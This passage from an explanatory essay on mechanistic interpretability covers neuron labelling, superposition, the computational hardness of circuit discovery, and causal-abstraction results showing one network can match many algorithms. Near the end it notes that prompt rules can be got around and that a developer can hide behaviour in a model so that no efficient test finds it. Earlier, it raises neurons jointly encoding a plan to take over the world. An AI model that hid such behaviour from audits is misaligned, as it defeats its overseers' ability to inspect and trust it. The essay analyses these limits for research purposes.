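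inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in experts look especially selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire tested, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

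The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, like the figures used to judge SAEs, so it doesn't show which predictions got worse. Weak activations may still determine the output in rare cases.

### Meaning carried by combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them all.

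One reply, suggested by Cammarata's treatment of the old car circuit, is that a combination of neurons matters only if something later in the network responds to it. Let $p$ be 1 when the neuron for pointed objects is active and 0 otherwise, and define $s$ the same way for the neuron for socks. Suppose that a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(p + s - 1.5)$, so it is active only when both of the others are. An audit of every neuron would include this one, and a good label for it would mention the combination.

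The reply works only if the component that responds is a neuron that someone has understood and that activates strongly enough to count. By Cammarata's own estimate, no one has understood tens of thousands of the poles in Qwen3-32B. Attention heads and the final unembedding matrix also respond to combinations, but an audit of neurons doesn't cover them.

Superposition would remain even if each neuron in Qwen3-32B had exactly one job. The model's 1.6 million neurons all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, or 320 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap. If the essay's claim is correct, researchers can skip untangling the neurons, but they would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another through the residual stream.

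Cammarata seems to accept part of this. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them "more as control flow", a programmer's term for the rules that decide which part of a program runs next. On this view, what matters about a neuron is what it lets through and what it blocks, which a list of topics doesn't show. He also expects each explained neuron to narrow down the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so he thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than finding only the parts that matter for something like deception. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

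Research on circuits supports the more modest part of this programme. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through MLP neurons, without training a dictionary, and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. Their test cases included subject–verb agreement, the rule that requires "the keys are" and not "the keys is". According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the neuron circuits for this task were about as small and as faithful as those built from SAE features. Some of Arora and Wu's team work at Transluce, the laboratory that traced Llama's mistake about 9.9 and 9.11 through neurons in 2024.

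This removes much of the reason to train a dictionary first, at least for some tasks. It also avoids reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model, not an approximation of it. But matching SAEs is a weak standard, given the control tests of the past two years, and circuits for grammatical tasks have the limits already seen in GPT-2 small.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined what transcoders, the networks behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, add to a model's own neurons. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with the same input and output directions and similar activations. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the MLP block's computation and were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The features that did not match a neuron varied with the random seed and did not reproduce how the MLP block responds to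 small changes in its input.

These results favour neurons, but the unmatched features also included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. Their dependence on the seed suggests that some may be products of the transcoder's training. If others are real, even a complete and correct list of what every neuron does would leave them out.

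## Mathematical limits on complete explanation

Nobody has completely explained an ordinary language model, but that doesn't prove it's impossible. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove general results about what explaining a network requires. A theorem can establish more than another failed experiment, but it applies only to networks that meet its assumptions.

### The cost of finding a circuit

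Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that also forms a transformer's MLP blocks. They turned the informal search for circuits into precisely defined problems and asked how the computation needed grows with the size of the network. One of these problems, the *bounded local sufficient circuit*, starts with a network $M$, a single input $x$ and a size limit $u$. The task is to find a set $C$ of neurons that gives the same output when the rest of the network is absent,

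$$C(x) = M(x), \qquad |C| \le u$$

or to establish that no such set exists.

Suppose four neurons feed the output and contribute 8, 5, 3 and −8 on a given input, for a total of 8. The first neuron gives 8 by itself, so it is a circuit of size 1. The second and third together also give 8. With four neurons, we can quickly try every combination, but a network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons.

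Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on $x$, but no known method quickly finds one in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem stays hard for shallow networks and small circuits. Finding a circuit guaranteed to be only slightly larger than the smallest one is also hard.

A complete explanation would need circuits that match the network on every possible input, and these are harder still to find. Even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult, because it might fail on an untested input. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this added difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

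Some related problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A program removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then puts the last one back. In the example above, removing the neuron that contributes 5 changes the output immediately, so a program that started there would return all four neurons, although one is enough. Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing search programs are well suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why their results often include unnecessary parts.

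It is also easy to find neurons that are active on every input in one list and inactive on every input in another. Researchers do something similar when they label neurons. This may be one reason they have labelled hundreds of thousands of neurons but traced few circuits.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Even if no efficient method works on every network, one may still work on the networks that training produces. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true, for example, is also NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve very large formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit searches into such formulas so that these programs can solve them.

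Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is weak, because a bad circuit may result from a flaw in the search program rather than from the network's structure. The networks for modular addition had enough regular structure for people to find the algorithm by hand. The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept an approximation. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate circuits to future work.

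### Why undecidability is the wrong objection

Some people go further and claim that explaining a network is undecidable, meaning that no program could do it for every network, even with unlimited time. They usually cite the halting problem or Rice's theorem, which states that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

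These theorems concern programs that may run forever or accept inputs of any length. A transformer with fixed weights performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If its prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a program could in principle run the model on each one and check the result. There are far too many prompts, even short ones, for anyone to do this, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer method can sometimes avoid.

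Undecidability can become relevant again when a model is part of a larger system. An agent with unlimited running time and an unlimited external memory that it can read and write could in principle simulate any program. Questions about what such an agent will eventually do can therefore be undecidable, even if every step of the model is fully explained.

### Many explanations for one network

Even a successful search may find only one of many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate. They tried finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, and they tried starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the activations. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.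 With the second, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places.

A network with two neurons shows how a circuit can have two interpretations. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and determines whether exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x+y), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

An output above ½ counts as a yes. One researcher might say that $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, and another that it detects whether at least one is on. They can test their descriptions by swapping activations between input pairs. If they take the value of $h_1$ from (1, 1) and insert it into (0, 1), the output is 2, which counts as a yes, as both descriptions predict. Both also predict the right answer for every other possible swap of either neuron's activation.

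This ambiguity is harmless because the second description is only a coarser version of the first. It would matter more if two explanations passed the same tests but predicted different behaviour on untested inputs.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the work of Méloux and colleagues and prove a more general result. It concerns causal abstraction, a formal theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

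$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as a swapped activation. The map $\omega$ gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. If we intervene on the network and translate the result, we should get the same answer as if we had made the corresponding change in the algorithm.

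Researchers usually allow only linear maps between activations and variables, but the definition itself permits any map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without this restriction, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
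- Every possible output can be produced from every layer by some choice of activations.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input and calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm. When a researcher replaces that value, the map selects an activation that makes the later layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

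Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task studied in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Complex maps perfectly matched this algorithm to models with random weights at every size, although these models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match for the largest model only once it was fully trained.

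The result resembles an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the object's parts to have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger form of the argument because it holds even with that requirement.

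### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, but a linear map may miss nonlinear features. For instance, small recurrent networks can store a sequence by encoding each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model.

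Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps were more likely to produce such false pathways, but the most restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

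*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes the restriction further by using linear maps that can't make any vector longer, so they can't amplify a weak signal in the activations into a strong one. The paper notes that even with this restriction, there may be several valid ways to match a network to an algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very complicated, but they deny that this is always a good explanation. A good explanation should be compact and predict what happens in new situations. For example, if a child sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing, we might conclude that she checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. We would then expect her to succeed with arrows instead of faces. If she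 fails, she probably learned a narrower rule.

Sutter and colleagues' maps failed such a test. They no longer matched the network to the algorithm when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new inputs is a better reply than banning nonlinear maps, because it does not require researchers to know in advance how a network stores its features. But the new inputs have to be different enough, since the same maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, even in networks with random weights. Compact proofs also help, because a map that just looks up every input does not make a proof shorter.

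These theorems don't rule out a complete explanation. A network can have several correct explanations, just as source code and machine instructions can both describe the same program. But the theorems do mean that matching a network's behaviour under a set of interventions is not enough to establish that the network uses a particular algorithm.

### Whether a huge model has a short description

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a different objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers want a description of an enormous model that is detailed but short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense such a model's behaviour into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, the model probably needn't have been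 so complex. Simplifying the description would also lose rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

The last point is strong, but a network's size is a poor guide to the length of its explanation. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 226,000 weights, and its algorithm can be stated in a few lines. A short description may also explain nothing. A few lines of code and the starting number of a random number generator can exactly reproduce a network with 32 billion random weights, which takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

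We can get a better estimate by measuring how much information a model can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits it took to record the data using the trained model's predictions. For example, a random token from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes 10 bits to record. If the model gives that token a probability of ½, recording it takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 9. As the amount of training data grew, the total stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

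For a model with 32 billion parameters, this gives

$$32 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 115 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 14.4 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A 100,000-word book takes up about 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so 14.4 gigabytes is about 24,000 books. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 80 years of full-time work.

This is a rough estimate. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had 6.9 million parameters, so we are extrapolating by a factor of more than 4,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test on another family of transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter, which would give 3.1 gigabytes. It also warns that these measurements show how much the models stored, which may be less than their architecture could store. The only certain limit for the 32-billion-parameter model is the size of its weights,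 64 gigabytes.

A model may also store much less than its capacity allows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network for modular addition could store about 100 kilobytes. A table of all 12,769 answers would need 11 kilobytes, and the rule that replaces the table fits on one line. A capacity of 14.4 gigabytes therefore doesn't prove that a language model needs a long explanation, though it makes this plausible, because such a model has to store many unrelated facts.

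The question may be impossible to settle exactly. As Morris and colleagues note, no program can calculate the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data. Writing a short description of a model proves that one exists, but there is no general way to prove that none exists.

### Long explanations and tables of facts

A defender of complete explanation could reply that an explanation of a language model can be very long, provided people can search it. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, but engineers can find the part that matters for a particular fault.

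Being able to search a long explanation is a good answer to the demand that it fit in a single paragraph. Searching works best when each question involves only a small part of the explanation, which may not be true of language models, since the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Another AI system could read an explanation of that length, but people would then have to trust its summary. Searching also works only if the reader knows what to look for.

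Another reply is that an explanation could describe the model's mechanisms and leave its facts in a table. An explanation of how a model recalls a capital city needn't include every capital, just as a description of a telephone directory needn't include every number. If facts made up 90% of the 14.4 gigabytes, the mechanisms would take up 1.4 gigabytes, or about 2,400 books. If facts made up 99.9%, the mechanisms would fill only 24 books, which a person could read.

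Nobody has measured this share. Morris and colleagues separate what a model memorises about its particular training data from what it learns about text in general. They found that once the data exceeded the model's capacity, memorisation fell and the model began to learn general patterns. But their distinction differs from the one needed here, because they estimate general knowledge with a larger model trained on more text. A widely known fact, such as the capital of France, would mostly count as general knowledge, even though it belongs in the table.

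The table also doesn't solve the problem of rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. It can list the exceptions researchers have found, but it can't show whether there are others. Similarly, a feature that an SAE misses can look like noise in the SAE's error.

### Proving that something is absent

One example is enough to prove that a model contains a particular mechanism, but proving that the mechanism is absent requires ruling out every place and every form in which it could occur.

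The problem of *circuit robustness*, studied by Adolfi and colleagues, is to determine whether a network's output on one input stays the same whichever neurons we remove from a given set, up to some maximum number. A single combination that changes the output proves that the answer is no, but a yes has to hold for every combination. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 neurons, but 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$. The problem is coNP-complete, so we can quickly check a proof of "no", but some "yes" answers probably have no short proof. Bushnaq and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested whether parts of a model were unnecessary in any combination.

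The same difficulty arises for inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to check whether part of an input determines a network's output regardless of the rest. For multilayer perceptrons, this check is also coNP-complete. An auditor faces a similar problem in checking whether a system prompt that forbids insecure code will prevent it whatever the user types. She can show that the prompt fails by finding one message that gets around it, but she can't prove that it always works just because many attempts have failed.

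Random testing can still put an upper bound on how often a model fails. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 3 in a million. But a model that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. A low failure rate on random prompts also offers little protection against an attacker who knows what triggers a failure. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so well that no efficient test will find it.

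Despite these results, we can sometimes prove absence by ruling out many cases at once. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than any other, and an unexplained part of the network can change this lead by at most 2 on any input. Then we know that part can't change the answer, without explaining it or trying every input. But three such parts could together reduce the lead by 6, enough to change the answer, and a proof has to allow for that worst case, as the compact proofs did.
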